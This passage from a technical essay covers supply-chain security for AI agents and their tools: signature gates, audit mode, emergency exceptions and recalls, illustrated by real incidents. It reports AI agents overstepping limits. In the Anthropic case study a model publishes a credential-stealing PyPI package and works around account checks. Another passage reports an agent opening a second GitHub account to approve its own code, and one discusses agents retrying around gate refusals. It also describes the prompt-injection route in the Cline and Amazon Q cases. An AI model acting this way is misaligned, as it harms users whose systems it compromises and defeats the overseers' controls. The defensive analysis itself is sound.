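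The pattern for accepted signers needs the same care. An example in *Sigstore*, from the documentation for the Kyverno admission controller, accepts any signing workflow on GitHub. Anyone who copies it will accept images from an attacker who can push to the registry and sign from their own repository. A pattern that allows anything after `https://github.com/lampshop` would also accept an organisation called lampshop-fake.

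Sigstore's documentation seems to contain the opposite mistake. It gives `https://github.com/mycompany/*/.github/workflows/*@*` as a regular expression, where an asterisk repeats the character before it instead of standing for any text. Read that way, the pattern doesn't match the company's normal workflows, so the gate would refuse the company's releases. Writing out the full identity of the one release workflow avoids both problems.

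Both controllers handle movable labels well, by replacing the tag in the request with the digest.

Vendors differ on whether to block or only warn by default. According to VMware, a policy in its version of policy-controller rejects images that fail validation unless the operator sets it to warn instead. Mirantis' *Container images signing and validation* describes a product that warns by default and whose enforcement mode is experimental. If enforcement blocks an artifact, Mirantis advises customers to send it to the support team and switch to warnings so they can resume work. That switch lifts the block on every image the product checks, including the suspect one.

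A policy's name also doesn't show whether it blocks anything. Kyverno's example *ImageValidatingPolicy* called `require-vulnerability-scan` is set to audit, so it reports images without a scan but lets them run. Another setting makes Kubernetes refuse requests when Kyverno can't be reached, so an outage would block even good images.

### Stages and required evidence

Before writing any rule, the shop lists the moves an artifact can make and decides what evidence each one needs.

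| Move | Required evidence |
|---|---|
| Build to test | Provenance attestation from the shop's release workflow |
| Test to production | The same, plus a signed test result for the same digest |
| Private store to public registry | The same, plus approval by someone who didn't write the change |
| Outside component to internal marketplace | The vetting record, signed by whoever approves updates |

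The evidence required to promote an artifact should increase with the harm a bad one could do. If an organization required all of it at the first step, developers would need approval before they could test anything, and they would soon look for ways to bypass the checks.

*Supply Chain Security for Tools and Prompts* (Kovi, 2026) points out that most teams control their code and container images but leave prompts, tool schemas and routing rules open to quick edits. In Kovi's example, an agent has to use a layer of approved definitions to answer questions about revenue. Someone changes a routing rule so that the agent writes its own database queries when that layer times out, someone else adds a raw query tool for troubleshooting, and a third edit to the prompt tells the agent to try harder when a policy blocks it. Together, these edits let the agent get around the company's data rules, even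 though nobody attacked the system.

Kovi recommends packing all these files into one signed bundle, which the agent's software verifies before loading. The release process also compares what the agent can do before and after the change and asks for extra approval if its abilities have grown. At the shop, the comparison would catch a developer who brings back `run_sql` to debug a slow query. Kovi gives no figures for how often the comparison finds something, but it takes little work because the tool list is a file.

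### The rule in pseudocode

```text
promote(reference, target):
    digest = look_up_digest(reference)
    if digest is on the withdrawn list: refuse "withdrawn"

    for each item of evidence that target requires:
        find the item for this artifact
        if there is none:                   refuse "unsigned"
        if its signature is invalid:        refuse "bad signature"
        if the signer may not give it:      refuse "unexpected signer"
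        if it names a different digest:     refuse "wrong digest"

    write the decision to the log
    copy the bytes with this digest to target

on any error or timeout: refuse "check incomplete"
```

The gate resolves the reference, which may be a tag, to a digest on the first line and never uses the tag again. The gate itself also copies the file, because if it only approved the promotion, someone else could copy the wrong file. It writes the log entry before copying, so a full disk on the log server stops promotions instead of letting them go unlogged.

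Programmers get the last line wrong most often. A function that verifies signatures may return false for a bad signature but raise an error when it can't reach the signing log. If the surrounding code catches the error, prints it and continues, an attacker can get an unsigned artifact through by making the log unreachable.

### Audit mode for agent cards

Switching this rule on today would probably block some of the shop's own legitimate releases. The shop should therefore run the gate in audit mode first, so that it logs every decision but blocks nothing.

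Red Hat's engineers built this safeguard for agent cards, the documents agents use to describe themselves to other agents. According to Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026), a card passes through a build pipeline and a store before other agents see it. Someone who gains access to the store can replace the card with one that redirects traffic or contains poisoned tool definitions. The existing checks would still pass because they identify the running program, not the origin of its card.

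The build workflow now signs each card through Sigstore. Rossoctl, the open-source program that manages the agents, verifies the signature and the signer and shows the results in the card's status, so a team can see which cards would fail. Audit mode doesn't block any cards. Once the team switches it off, a card with a bad signature never becomes active.

A card with no signature still becomes active, even under enforcement. Red Hat allows this because it takes a missing signature to mean that the team behind the card hasn't started signing yet, and the exemption lets companies move over gradually. This is sensible for a few weeks, but an attacker who can replace a card in the store can also leave out the signature. Until the exemption ends, enforcement stops only attackers who keep a signature that no longer matches the card.

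A company could close this gap without breaking old cards by recording the digests of its existing unsigned cards, accepting no other unsigned cards, and setting a date for the list to expire. Red Hat notes that the work is still in development and isn't part of a supported product.

### An invented audit of 1,000 promotions

Suppose the shop runs its gate in audit mode for four weeks and logs 1,000 promotions. These numbers are invented.

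| Result | Promotions | What the shop finds |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 940 | |
| Unsigned | 45 | 30 from an old build job with no signing step, 12 urgent fixes that people uploaded by hand, 3 unexplained |
| Unexpected signer | 10 | 8 from a workflow whose repository got a new name, 2 from a developer's personal login |
| Wrong digest | 5 | 4 rebuilt after testing, 1 with a moved tag that nobody admits to moving |

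A pass rate of 94% isn't enough to decide whether to enforce the gate, because it doesn't show where the failures are. If the old build job made only those 30 promotions, enforcement would stop that team's releases completely. Across the shop, the gate would refuse three promotions every working day.

The shop should investigate the rarest results first. A missing signature usually has an ordinary explanation, but an unexplained tag change may be an attack, and in audit mode the artifact behind the tag is already running. The shop should then investigate the three unexplained unsigned artifacts. The number of valid results, 940, also depends on which signers the rule accepts. If the rule accepted any signer, the audit would have reported 950.

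Three repairs remove 42 of the 60 failures. The shop adds a signing step to the old job, corrects the repository's name in the policy, and makes the release process promote the tested file instead of rebuilding it. The 12 urgent fixes need a quick route that still signs the files, because people will upload by hand again if the proper route takes an hour. If the other six failures kept recurring at the same rate, the gate would refuse about three promotions every two weeks, which is few enough for somebody to look into each one.

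A four-week audit may miss some activity. A job that runs once a quarter has only about a 30% chance of running during the audit, so the shop should start such jobs deliberately and also do a practice emergency release.

### Enforcement and exceptions

The shop can start enforcing different rules at different times. Google Cloud's *Enable dry-run mode* shows that Binary Authorization, Google's gate for containers, can apply audit mode to a single rule. With a similar setting, the shop could enforce the rule for the refund tool, which moves money, and keep auditing the website design.

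For each refusal, the gate logs the digest, the target, the reason, and the person or agent that requested the promotion. Repeated refusals for different reasons are worth noticing, because someone may be trying different ways to get past the gate.

Sooner or later the shop will need to release something that the gate refuses. Suppose refunds fail for every customer on a Friday evening and the test environment is down. An exception for that evening could look like this:

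```yaml
artifact: refund-tool 1.4.3
sha256: 77ab...90fe
target: production
waives: signed test result
reason: all refunds fail, test environment is down
approved_by: [Priya, Tom]
expires: Friday 23:00
```

The exception waives one requirement for one digest. The gate still requires the provenance attestation, so an attacker can't use the emergency to substitute a different build. Two people have to approve because one tired person at night may approve a request without checking it properly, and because an attacker might have stolen one account. The exception expires automatically at 23:00. Expiry stops further promotions but leaves version 1.4.3 running, so the shop also has to test that version on Monday.

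Google's override is broader. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* explains that the override deploys an image the policy would block, and that the audit log records each use automatically, even if the image would have passed. Automatic logging helps because people in an emergency forget to write things down, but only if somebody reads the entries afterwards and checks that nobody has left the override in a configuration file, where it would apply to later versions.

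### The agent as releaser

Suppose the shop lets an agent handle releases. The agent reads the list of changes, runs the tests, writes the release notes and requests promotion through the `propose_promotion` tool, which takes a digest, a target and a reason. The gate approves or rejects the request, and a separate service copies the artifact if it is approved.

The agent should have no credential that can write to production or the registry, or it could skip the gate with an ordinary upload. It shouldn't hold the signing key, since a prompt injection would then be enough to get malware signed. It also shouldn't be able to change the policy, the trust root or the signing workflow, since an agent that can edit that workflow can get artifacts signed without holding the key.

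The agent may draft a request for an exception but must not approve it. The two approvals should come from accounts that the agent can neither use nor create. In the test the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026, a Mythos 5 agent opened a second GitHub account to vouch for its own code. A gate that counts any two accounts would have accepted the second account's approval.

When the gate refuses, the agent should stop and report. Coding agents have usually learned to treat errors as problems to solve, and they may treat "signature not found", Kyverno's message for an unsigned image, the same way. The agent might rebuild the package, try another tag or publish under a slightly different name, and each attempt could be a well-formed call. The gate's reply can include a notice that the refusal is final and the name of a person to contact, but the agent can ignore that text. The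 harness should therefore also disable `propose_promotion` for that release until a person turns it on again.

A useful report is short: "Refund-tool 1.4.3 is not in production. The gate blocked it because the tests ran on 9b1e...07d4 and the proposed file is 77ab...90fe. I made no further attempts." The release team can start from the two digests, which would be harder to find if the agent had rebuilt the package four times.

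Stopping is sometimes overcautious, as when the signing job needed only another minute and a second attempt would have succeeded. The shop can have the gate wait a few minutes for missing evidence before it refuses, which is safer than letting the agent decide which refusals to take seriously.

### Delays and blocked fixes

The check is quick, and Kyverno's examples allow it 30 seconds at most. A gate that fails closed also stops promotions whenever a service it depends on is down. If that service is available 99.9% of the time, it is down for about 43 minutes a month, which would block about one in 1,000 promotions spread evenly over the month. On most days this does little harm, but outages and emergencies can have the same cause, and the blocked promotion may be the fix for a flaw that attackers are already using.

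The shop can reduce this risk by running two copies of the checker and keeping the evidence for the last few versions next to the files. If version 1.4.3 is broken, the gate can then approve a return to 1.4.2 without contacting an outside service.

An admission controller has an extra drawback, because Kubernetes also calls it before replacing a container whose machine has failed. If the checker is down at the time, a refund agent that passed last week can't start on another machine. The shop can reasonably let the controller cache its approval of a digest for a day or so, though an artifact withdrawn in the meantime could then start again. The gate should still refuse a new digest, which has no earlier approval. Red Hat avoids part of the problem by not placing its check in the path of every request, so a failure of the check doesn't stop the whole cluster.

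Whether the delays are worth it depends on what the gate would have stopped. Three releases from 2025 and 2026 give quite different answers.

### Cline: a leftover token

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line program on npm. In *Post-mortem*, Rizwan (2026) traces the theft to a workflow that Cline had added in December, in which Claude read incoming GitHub issues and could run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue whose title contained instructions for Claude.

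That workflow had few permissions, but it shared a cache with the workflow that published nightly test versions. An attacker could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine entries, then plant altered ones. When the nightly workflow loaded them, the attacker's code ran where it could access the publishing tokens. Khan, who discovered the vulnerability, writes in *Clinejection* that the nightly credentials had the same access as the production ones.

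Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, and Cline acted only after he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes, but deleted the wrong npm token when replacing the exposed one. Staff checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because that view didn't list the exposed one. Somebody used the exposed token eight days later.

Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in its `package.json`, which had a new version number and a command that installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent. The main program was identical, so a check of only that program's digest would have passed. Cline replaced the release after about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a small but noticeable rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Rizwan says that OpenClaw poses no security risk, but users had not asked for it, and the same command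 could have installed an infostealer.

A signature check at the registry would have stopped this release. Cline now publishes only through its build workflow, without long-lived tokens, and each version has an attestation that records its source commit and workflow run. With this setup, the leftover token would have been useless. A check on users' machines would have helped less at the time. Rizwan describes the attestations as new from version 2.4.0, so a user who required them would apparently have had to reject the genuine earlier versions too.

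The attacker could also have published from inside the nightly workflow, where the planted code ran. If a workflow can request valid attestations, code planted in it can request them for an attacker's package. Cline has stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials, which closes this route. A gate should also accept production releases only from the production workflow, so that compromising the nightly workflow isn't enough to get a release accepted.

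Afterwards, Cline checked its releases since December against its source code or build records and found no other unauthorised version. It also now tests whether old credentials still work instead of trusting a dashboard. Testing gates directly is good practice too.

### Anthropic: a package from a test

In the second case, the agent was the attacker. Claude Mythos 5 published a credential-stealing package on PyPI during a misconfigured security test, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the effort this took. PyPI required an email address, and the email provider required a phone number. The model looked for a free phone service, then tried and failed to get money for a paid one. It eventually found an email provider that didn't require a phone number.

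A signature requirement on PyPI might not have stopped the model. To sign through Sigstore, it would have needed a login from a provider such as Google or GitHub, which it might have obtained, since it had already opened an email account and a PyPI account. The signature would then have been valid but tied to an account nobody knew. A gate on Anthropic's own releases wouldn't have mattered, because the model used an account it had opened itself. A closed network would have stopped the upload, but the misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would also have blocked what the model did, but the test ran without them.

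A gate at the receiving end with a list of expected signers would have refused this package, because no company had approved it or its publisher. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic Incident*, argues that whoever installs packages has to provide the defence, since public registries will go on accepting uploads from anyone. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells such a defence, but the argument doesn't depend on its product. Even a simple rule against installing packages less than a day old would have been enough, because PyPI's security systems removed this one after about an hour. That rule would also delay an urgent security fix for a day, so it needs an exception process like the one above.

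No gate could have protected the security company's scanner, because its job is to install unknown packages. The package stole credentials from it, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. Sharma recommends running such scanners in short-lived environments that hold no useful credentials.

### Amazon Q: a malicious commit in an official release

In July 2025 an attacker got a malicious prompt into Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, through its extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) dates the change to 13 July and the public release, version 1.84.0, to 17 July. The prompt instructed an agent to wipe the user's files and their resources in Amazon's cloud, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*.

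AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a GitHub token in the build configuration had overly broad permissions. An attacker used it to commit code to the extension's repository, and the release process automatically included that code. A syntax error kept the code from running, which suggests that no test had run it before the release.

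A signature gate would not have stopped this release, because the official process built it from the official repository. A signature would have been valid, and a provenance attestation would have identified the right repository and the actual commit. To stop the release, the gate would have needed evidence about the change itself.

An example policy in Kyverno's documentation shows what such evidence could look like. It admits an image only with a signed code review record that names the repository, the branch and at least one of two accepted reviewers. Someone with the stolen token could add a commit but couldn't produce that record unless the token also gave access to the key that signs reviews. The policy doesn't check that the reviewer and the author are different people, so either of the two reviewers could approve their own change. A company that copies the policy should add that check.

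AWS replaced the token and released version 1.85.0 without the malicious code. It also removed 1.84.0 from distribution, but copies people had already installed remained. AWS published the digest of 1.84.0, so a company can add that digest to its gate's withdrawn list. The gate would miss a modified copy because its digest would be different.

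## Guarding against signed artifacts that are harmful

The Amazon Q release showed that an official build that would earn a valid signature can still contain harmful code. A valid signature does not prove that the signer is honest, that the build was free from an attacker's control, that the dependencies are sound, or that the code does only what its description says. Attackers have exploited the first two gaps in public releases, and the clearest demonstrations of the other two come from an experiment.

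### XZ: a signer who was the attacker

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in early 2024, contained a backdoor. The person behind them used the name Jia Tan, had contributed to the project for more than two years and had become a maintainer. On some systems the backdoor let the attacker run commands through SSH, the usual service for remote logins. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it in March 2024 because SSH logins were taking about half a second too long.

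Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) cite the case in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* as evidence that a release signed by a maintainer can contain hidden code. Checking the signature could not have helped because the attacker was a legitimate signer.

Provenance would have helped a little. The script that activated the backdoor was in the release archives but not in the public repository, so a build from the repository would have left it out. Jia Tan could still have committed the script openly and hoped that nobody read it. Requiring someone else to approve each change would have been a bigger obstacle, though a patient attacker might have used a second fake identity to approve the changes.

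### TanStack: malware with valid provenance

TanStack publishes popular JavaScript libraries. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its npm packages, all with valid provenance attestations. Nobody stole an npm token. InfoQ (2026) reports that the attacker used permissions the build workflow already had. TanStack's *Postmortem* gives the steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change from a copy of the repository. A workflow that measures package size built the proposed code automatically, with access to the main repository's build cache.
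2. That code put altered files into the cache, under the name the release workflow would later look up. The attacker then emptied the proposal and closed it.
3. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated change. The release workflow started and loaded the altered files.
4. The attacker's program searched the build machine's memory for the token that identifies the workflow, and used it to publish straight to npm.

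The attestations named the right repository, workflow and branch, and the packages did come from that workflow. The malware stole cloud, GitHub, npm and SSH credentials from machines that installed the packages, and republished the victims' own packages with the same code inside. SLSA (2026), the project behind the build levels, counts more than 170 further packages.

Several reports said the packages had attestations at SLSA build level 3, the highest. The SLSA project replies that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, which doesn't require the platform to isolate builds from one another. Level 3 requires the platform to prevent one build from planting files in another's cache, so a platform that met it would have stopped this attack. The project has an interest in defending its levels, but this requirement is in the specification.

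The table shows how some possible checks would have treated the packages.

| Check | Result for the malicious packages |
|---|---|
| The attestation is valid | Pass |
| It names the expected repository, workflow and branch | Pass |
| The workflow run finished successfully | Fail, since both runs ended in failure |
| A separate workflow signed a test result for the same digest | Fail, since the tests had failed |
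| The release is at least a day old | Fail on the first day, when the warnings appeared |
| An independent build from the same source matches | Fail, where builds are reproducible |

SLSA suggests watching for packages that come from failed runs. A gate that does this has to wait for the run's final status, because the attacker published eight seconds before the first run ended and six seconds before the second ended.

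That check worked only because the malware broke the tests, which TanStack considers luck. TanStack had no alerts of its own and learned of the attack from outside researchers. TanStack says the researchers took 20 minutes to detect it, although its timeline suggests closer to half an hour.

### A bad dependency under a good signature

A publisher's signature on a package covers any dependencies included in it, even if the publisher hasn't read them. If the package only names its dependencies, the installer fetches them separately, and the signature doesn't cover their contents.

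Aun and colleagues built an example of the first kind. They took a working MCP server and published a signed update whose only change was a newer, compromised version of one dependency. The signature was valid and the server still worked, but private data leaked in all three trials. It leaked again in all three when the researchers limited the files and internet addresses the server could use.

### An OCR tool that leaks to an allowed address

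The same researchers also hid code in the tool itself. Their signed MCP server turns scanned documents into text (optical character recognition, or OCR) by sending them to an outside service, which the paper calls ocr.example. The operator lets that service receive finance documents but not personnel records.

An agent uses the server to summarise a salary sheet, and nothing leaves the machine. Two calls later, the agent uses it to read an invoice. The server sends the invoice to ocr.example, as it should, but also appends the salary sheet it kept from the first call. The signature is valid, the address is on the allowed list, and the agent gets the text it requested.

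The researchers tested this against MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source defence from Meta that enforces limits on MCP tools from inside the Linux kernel. It blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address in all three trials of every configuration that used its kernel controls, but the salary sheet reached ocr.example in all three trials of all seven configurations. MCPGuard controls where a program connects, as Meta designed it to, but doesn't examine which documents go into a permitted request.

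To see whether the result depended on their own code, Aun and colleagues had a language model write additional malicious tools. Of 189 attempts, 91 produced working tools that leaked data when no defense was in place. An allowlist of destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to an address the attacker owned, but none of the 20 that sent it to an allowed address. The allowlist therefore stopped 78% of the working tools, but that figure depends on how many of each kind the researchers requested, and an attacker who knows about the allowlist would write only tools that send data to allowed addresses.

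Such an attacker also needs access to the data sent to the allowed address. This requirement is a real restriction if the address belongs to a large, unrelated company, but a weak one if the tool's publisher also runs the service, which seems plausible for OCR.

Vetting would not reliably have caught these tools either. After the researchers disguised the code of 52 handwritten malicious updates, a scan of the files flagged one. A trial of three calls with decoy data flagged 28, but missed tools that activated only on a later call or a particular document.

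### A separate copy of the tool for each destination

Aun and colleagues propose to leave the hidden code in place and control what data it can access. They call the method germline execution, after the biological idea that traits a body acquires during life don't pass into its germ cells.

When the operator installs a tool, the system checks the signature and starts the tool in a clean process that never receives user data. For each call, a trusted program called the broker makes disposable copies of that process. Each copy gets only the documents that its destination may see, and the broker destroys it afterwards. Every document has a set of labels, every destination has a set of clearances, and the rule is:

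```text
document x may go to destination d  if  labels(x) ⊆ clearances(d)

labels(invoice)         = {finance}
labels(salary sheet)    = {hr}
clearances(ocr.example) = {finance}
clearances(agent)       = {finance, hr}
```

Suppose one call involves both documents. The broker makes two copies of the tool. The first holds only the invoice, and the broker delivers only this copy's requests to ocr.example. The second holds both documents, and the broker returns its result to the agent. If the second copy tries to contact ocr.example, the broker blocks the request and compares it with the first copy's. A difference may be evidence that the tool is mixing in data it shouldn't send.

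In the earlier attack, the salary sheet and the invoice arrived in different calls. The copy that read the salary sheet no longer exists when the invoice arrives, so the hidden code has nothing to append. The broker also has nothing to compare, so the operator can be protected from a malicious tool without ever learning that it is malicious.

The broker makes a copy for every destination that the tool's manifest declares, even if the tool never contacts it. If the broker instead waited until the fuller copy tried to reach ocr.example, the tool could leak one bit of the salary sheet per call through whether it tried. In a test of that version, the outside service recovered an entire 64-bit secret in 64 calls.

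### The 153 attack runs

The main test had 51 attack cases with three trials each.

| Defence | Runs with a detected leak, of 153 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and pinned key | 114 | 74.5% |
| The same, with labels on each reply | 108 | 70.6% |
| The same, with limits on files and destinations | 51 | 33.3% |
| The same, with a new process for every call | 15 | 9.8% |
| Germline execution with one copy per call | 9 | 5.9% |
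| Full germline execution | 0 | 0% |

The fifth row is an ablation, a version with one part removed to measure what that part contributes. Without separate copies for separate destinations, a tool can still mix documents within a single call.

Every count in the paper's breakdown by type of attack is a multiple of three, so the three trials of each case seem to have always agreed. The 153 runs are therefore closer to 51 observations. If those were a random sample of attacks, zero leaks would still be consistent with a true leak rate of almost 6%, about the same as the ablation's. More repetitions would add little information, because most of these attacks are ordinary code that does the same thing every time. It would be much more informative to test new attacks from people who want to break the defence.

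The same team wrote the attacks, the defence and the program that detects leaks. The detector looks for markers planted in each private document, in plain text and several encodings, so it could miss a leak in an unusual encoding. The paper's mathematical proof is stronger evidence, because it shows that what a destination receives depends only on documents it is allowed to receive, whatever the tool's code does and however it encodes the data.

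The proof needs five assumptions:

- The kernel, the broker, the signature check and the operator's labels are correct.
- The clean process has never held user data, which the broker checks before making each copy.
- A copy can communicate only through the broker. The proof ignores signals hidden in timing.
- The names and labels of documents are public, along with the other arguments of a call.
- A destination may remember everything it has received, so the broker treats each reply as if it contained all of that.

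The fourth is easy to violate by accident. A copy that isn't allowed to see a document still gets its filename, and a name like "dismissal-letter-Martin.pdf" reveals a good deal by itself.

A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and each further copy added about 56 milliseconds. In the harmless test session, 31 of 33 calls needed only one copy. A complete agent task took 2.04 seconds, compared with 1.81 to 1.97 seconds under the other defences, and each additional tool kept ready used about 12 megabytes of memory. Labelling documents and deciding what each destination may receive is probably a larger burden than the added time and memory. Tools that keep data between calls must also store it through the broker.

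The broker can't copy servers that run on someone else's machines, which included most of the MCP servers in Ox Security's study. Instead, it controls what these servers receive and puts the most cautious label on every reply. In one test, this blocked three harmless public posts, compared with one under ordinary labels. The method also doesn't prevent harm that involves no leak, such as a request to delete a record.

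### Metere's four verification levels

Metere also starts from the fact that a signature does not establish how a skill will behave, but uses it to decide when the agent needs permission. Without a further check, the runtime would have to ask a person before every irreversible action, which would soon cause approval fatigue. Each skill's manifest therefore records one of four verification levels.

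| Level | What it takes | When the runtime asks |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Before every irreversible action |
| Declared | An accepted signer has examined the skill and attests that its effects stay within its listed capabilities | Before irreversible actions outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with adversarial inputs | As for declared, and the runtime ends the session if the effects don't match the log |
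| Formal | A tool has proved that the behaviour stays within the list | As for tested |

Reversible actions don't need approval at any level, because the runtime holds them in a buffer and can undo them. Nobody can raise a skill's level during a session.

The number of approval requests falls only when an artifact moves from unverified to declared. If the shop's invoice skill sends 200 emails a week, an unverified version causes 200 requests, while a declared version that lists the accountant's mail server may cause none. One person's reading of the skill then replaces all 200 approvals, and the declared level doesn't indicate how carefully that person read it. An attacker could also make the declaration, as Jia Tan, the maintainer who put a backdoor in XZ, could have done.

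An implementer also has to settle a contradiction in the paper. In the section on capabilities, the gate denies any action outside the skill's list, but in the section on the gate, it sends such an action to the approver, who may allow it. Denial is safer, but it would stop an unverified skill with an incomplete list from working at all.

Metere lets the operator assign approval decisions to a person, a written policy or a remote service, or refuse every request. If a person is deciding and doesn't answer within the time limit, Metere treats the request as refused.

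These levels would probably not have stopped the OCR leak. The tool would honestly declare that it contacts ocr.example, so a declared version would send the salary sheet without asking for approval. At the unverified level, an employee would be asked to approve contact with the usual OCR service and would have little reason to refuse. The check at the tested level compares the actions that happened with the approved ones in the log, and contacting ocr.example would appear in both.

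### What a proof about a skill can cover

Metere calls the formal level aspirational, but it is at least a clear goal for the scripts in a skill. A proof could show that a script never writes outside one folder, whatever its input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried.

Written instructions are different because they have no fixed behaviour to prove anything about. An agent's response to "send the finished invoice to the right contact" depends on the model, the rest of its context and what the customer wrote. A proof also applies to particular bytes, but the same sentence may have a different effect if the shop switches models, even though the skill's digest hasn't changed.

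One can instead prove properties of the limits around the skill. If the harness blocks every recipient except the accountant, the agent cannot send an invoice to anyone else, whatever the skill contains. Aun and colleagues prove a result of this kind, which holds for malicious tools as well as benign ones because it does not rely on examining their code.

Neither kind of proof covers a harmful choice within the limits. Suppose the invoice skill tells the agent to round every total up to the next ten euros. The totals would be wrong even though the agent writes only the files it is allowed to write. To rule this out, somebody has to define a correct total, and ordinary code can then add up the lines and compare. For an instruction such as "remind late payers politely", nobody can write down the condition a proof would need.

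### Recalling a signed artifact

Suppose the shop learns that its signed OCR server has been leaking documents. The recall has five steps.

1. Add the bad digest to the withdrawn list, so that the promotion gate and the agents refuse it, and disconnect the machines that are running it.
2. Decide whether to withdraw trust from the version or from the signer.
3. Find every installation by digest: on servers, laptops and build machines, and in caches and container images.
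4. Remove the copies and anything they left behind. If the code ran with broad permissions, reinstall the machine.
5. Replace every credential the artifact could reach, and test that the old ones no longer work.

The second step depends on what went wrong. If an honest signer released one bad version, blocking its digest is enough. If somebody took over the build, everything from that workflow is suspect until its owners have fixed the vulnerability and checked their releases. A dishonest signer has to be removed from the trust root, and their earlier releases have to be reviewed. Blocking too much also shuts out good packages. A company that refused all 295 TanStack packages because 42 were bad would have lost the other 253.

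The shop can start looking for installations with published lists. OSV (2026) lists the affected versions of each TanStack package, and GitLab notes that each package had exactly two. The shop can then search by digest to find copies stored under another name. Both searches are quick if the shop has recorded what it installed where, so that it doesn't have to examine every machine.

OpenAI had to withdraw trust from the certificates it used to sign its apps after a malware attack. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware ran on two employees' devices and took a limited set of credentials from code repositories those employees could access. The repositories contained the signing certificates. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but replaced them all.

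OpenAI announced this on 13 May and scheduled full revocation of the old macOS certificate for 12 June. Revoking it at once could have made macOS block new downloads and first launches of genuine OpenAI apps. To limit the risk in the meantime, OpenAI worked to stop any new notarisation with the old certificate. Notarisation is Apple's separate approval of an app, and macOS blocks downloaded apps without it by default. Existing apps already had this approval, but a new fake couldn't get it. OpenAI said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw misuse.

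The fifth step is easy to do incompletely, so it is safer to replace every credential the machine could reach than to work out which ones the attacker took. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the company replaced its exposed credentials on 11 May and believed it had found them all, but had missed one. On 14 May an attacker began using it, copied all the company's repositories and then demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs did not pay. After confirming the break-in on 16 May, the company needed about 30 hours to replace or suspend every credential that might have been accessible. Cline made a similar mistake when it deleted the wrong token.

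The shop should start with the tokens that can publish packages or move money, because a thief can use those to do lasting harm within minutes. In June 2026, GitHub added a way for users to revoke exposed credentials themselves.

### Why removal from a registry is not enough

A publisher may not be able to remove a bad package quickly. npm does not let publishers unpublish a package that other packages depend on, and nearly all the affected TanStack packages had such dependents. TanStack could only mark them as deprecated and ask npm's security staff to remove the files, and people could still install the malware for some hours.

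Removing a package from a registry also stops only future downloads from that registry. Installed copies keep running, as they did after the skills.sh campaign, and an internal mirror or saved container image can reintroduce the package later. Credentials the package has already stolen still work. If the package contains a worm, the same code may already be in other packages under other publishers' names, each with a different digest.

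### The charge of false assurance

Critics of signing can cite TanStack. A developer who checked provenance would have seen that the package came from the right repository, and might have checked nothing else. The mistaken reports of level 3 attestations made the packages sound even safer. Metere argues that most harnesses trust a skill with a valid signature and a suitable clearance without checking its behaviour. If that is right, signing could make some operators less careful than they would be with an unsigned file.

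Signatures still reduce the number of people who can attack. An attacker needed to run code inside TanStack's own release workflow to get those attestations. Cline had no such requirement, so a leftover token was enough. According to SLSA, even level 2 provenance works against impostors, because they can't produce an attestation from a repository they don't control. Insiders and skilled intruders can still attack, so the remaining attacks may be worse on average.

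Signing can make a recall more complete, but a recall is possible without it. A digest identifies copies of a known bad file whether or not anyone signed it. An attestation can also lead investigators to related files that nobody has reported yet. For example, the first public report on TanStack listed 14 of the 42 packages. Attestations that name the workflow run let an investigator look for other packages from the same run, which should lead to the other 28.

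When the malware arrived, OpenAI was introducing software that validates packages' provenance and a minimum age for new packages, but the two affected devices didn't have the new settings yet. The minimum age would have blocked the download. A provenance check alone would probably have passed it, since the attestations were valid. GitHub's update service, Dependabot, now also waits three days by default before it proposes a new version, except for security fixes. A three-day wait would not have stopped XZ, whose backdoored releases were public for about five weeks before Freund found them.

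The reply is the better argument on whether to require signatures, because dropping the requirement would let in anyone with a stolen token without stopping attackers who can sign. But the critics are right about what happens after the check, and an operator can see how far their objection applies by listing what the harness skips when a signature is valid. If it skips the isolated test run, the limits on destinations or the approval of payments, an attacker who takes over one trusted build workflow bypasses those too.
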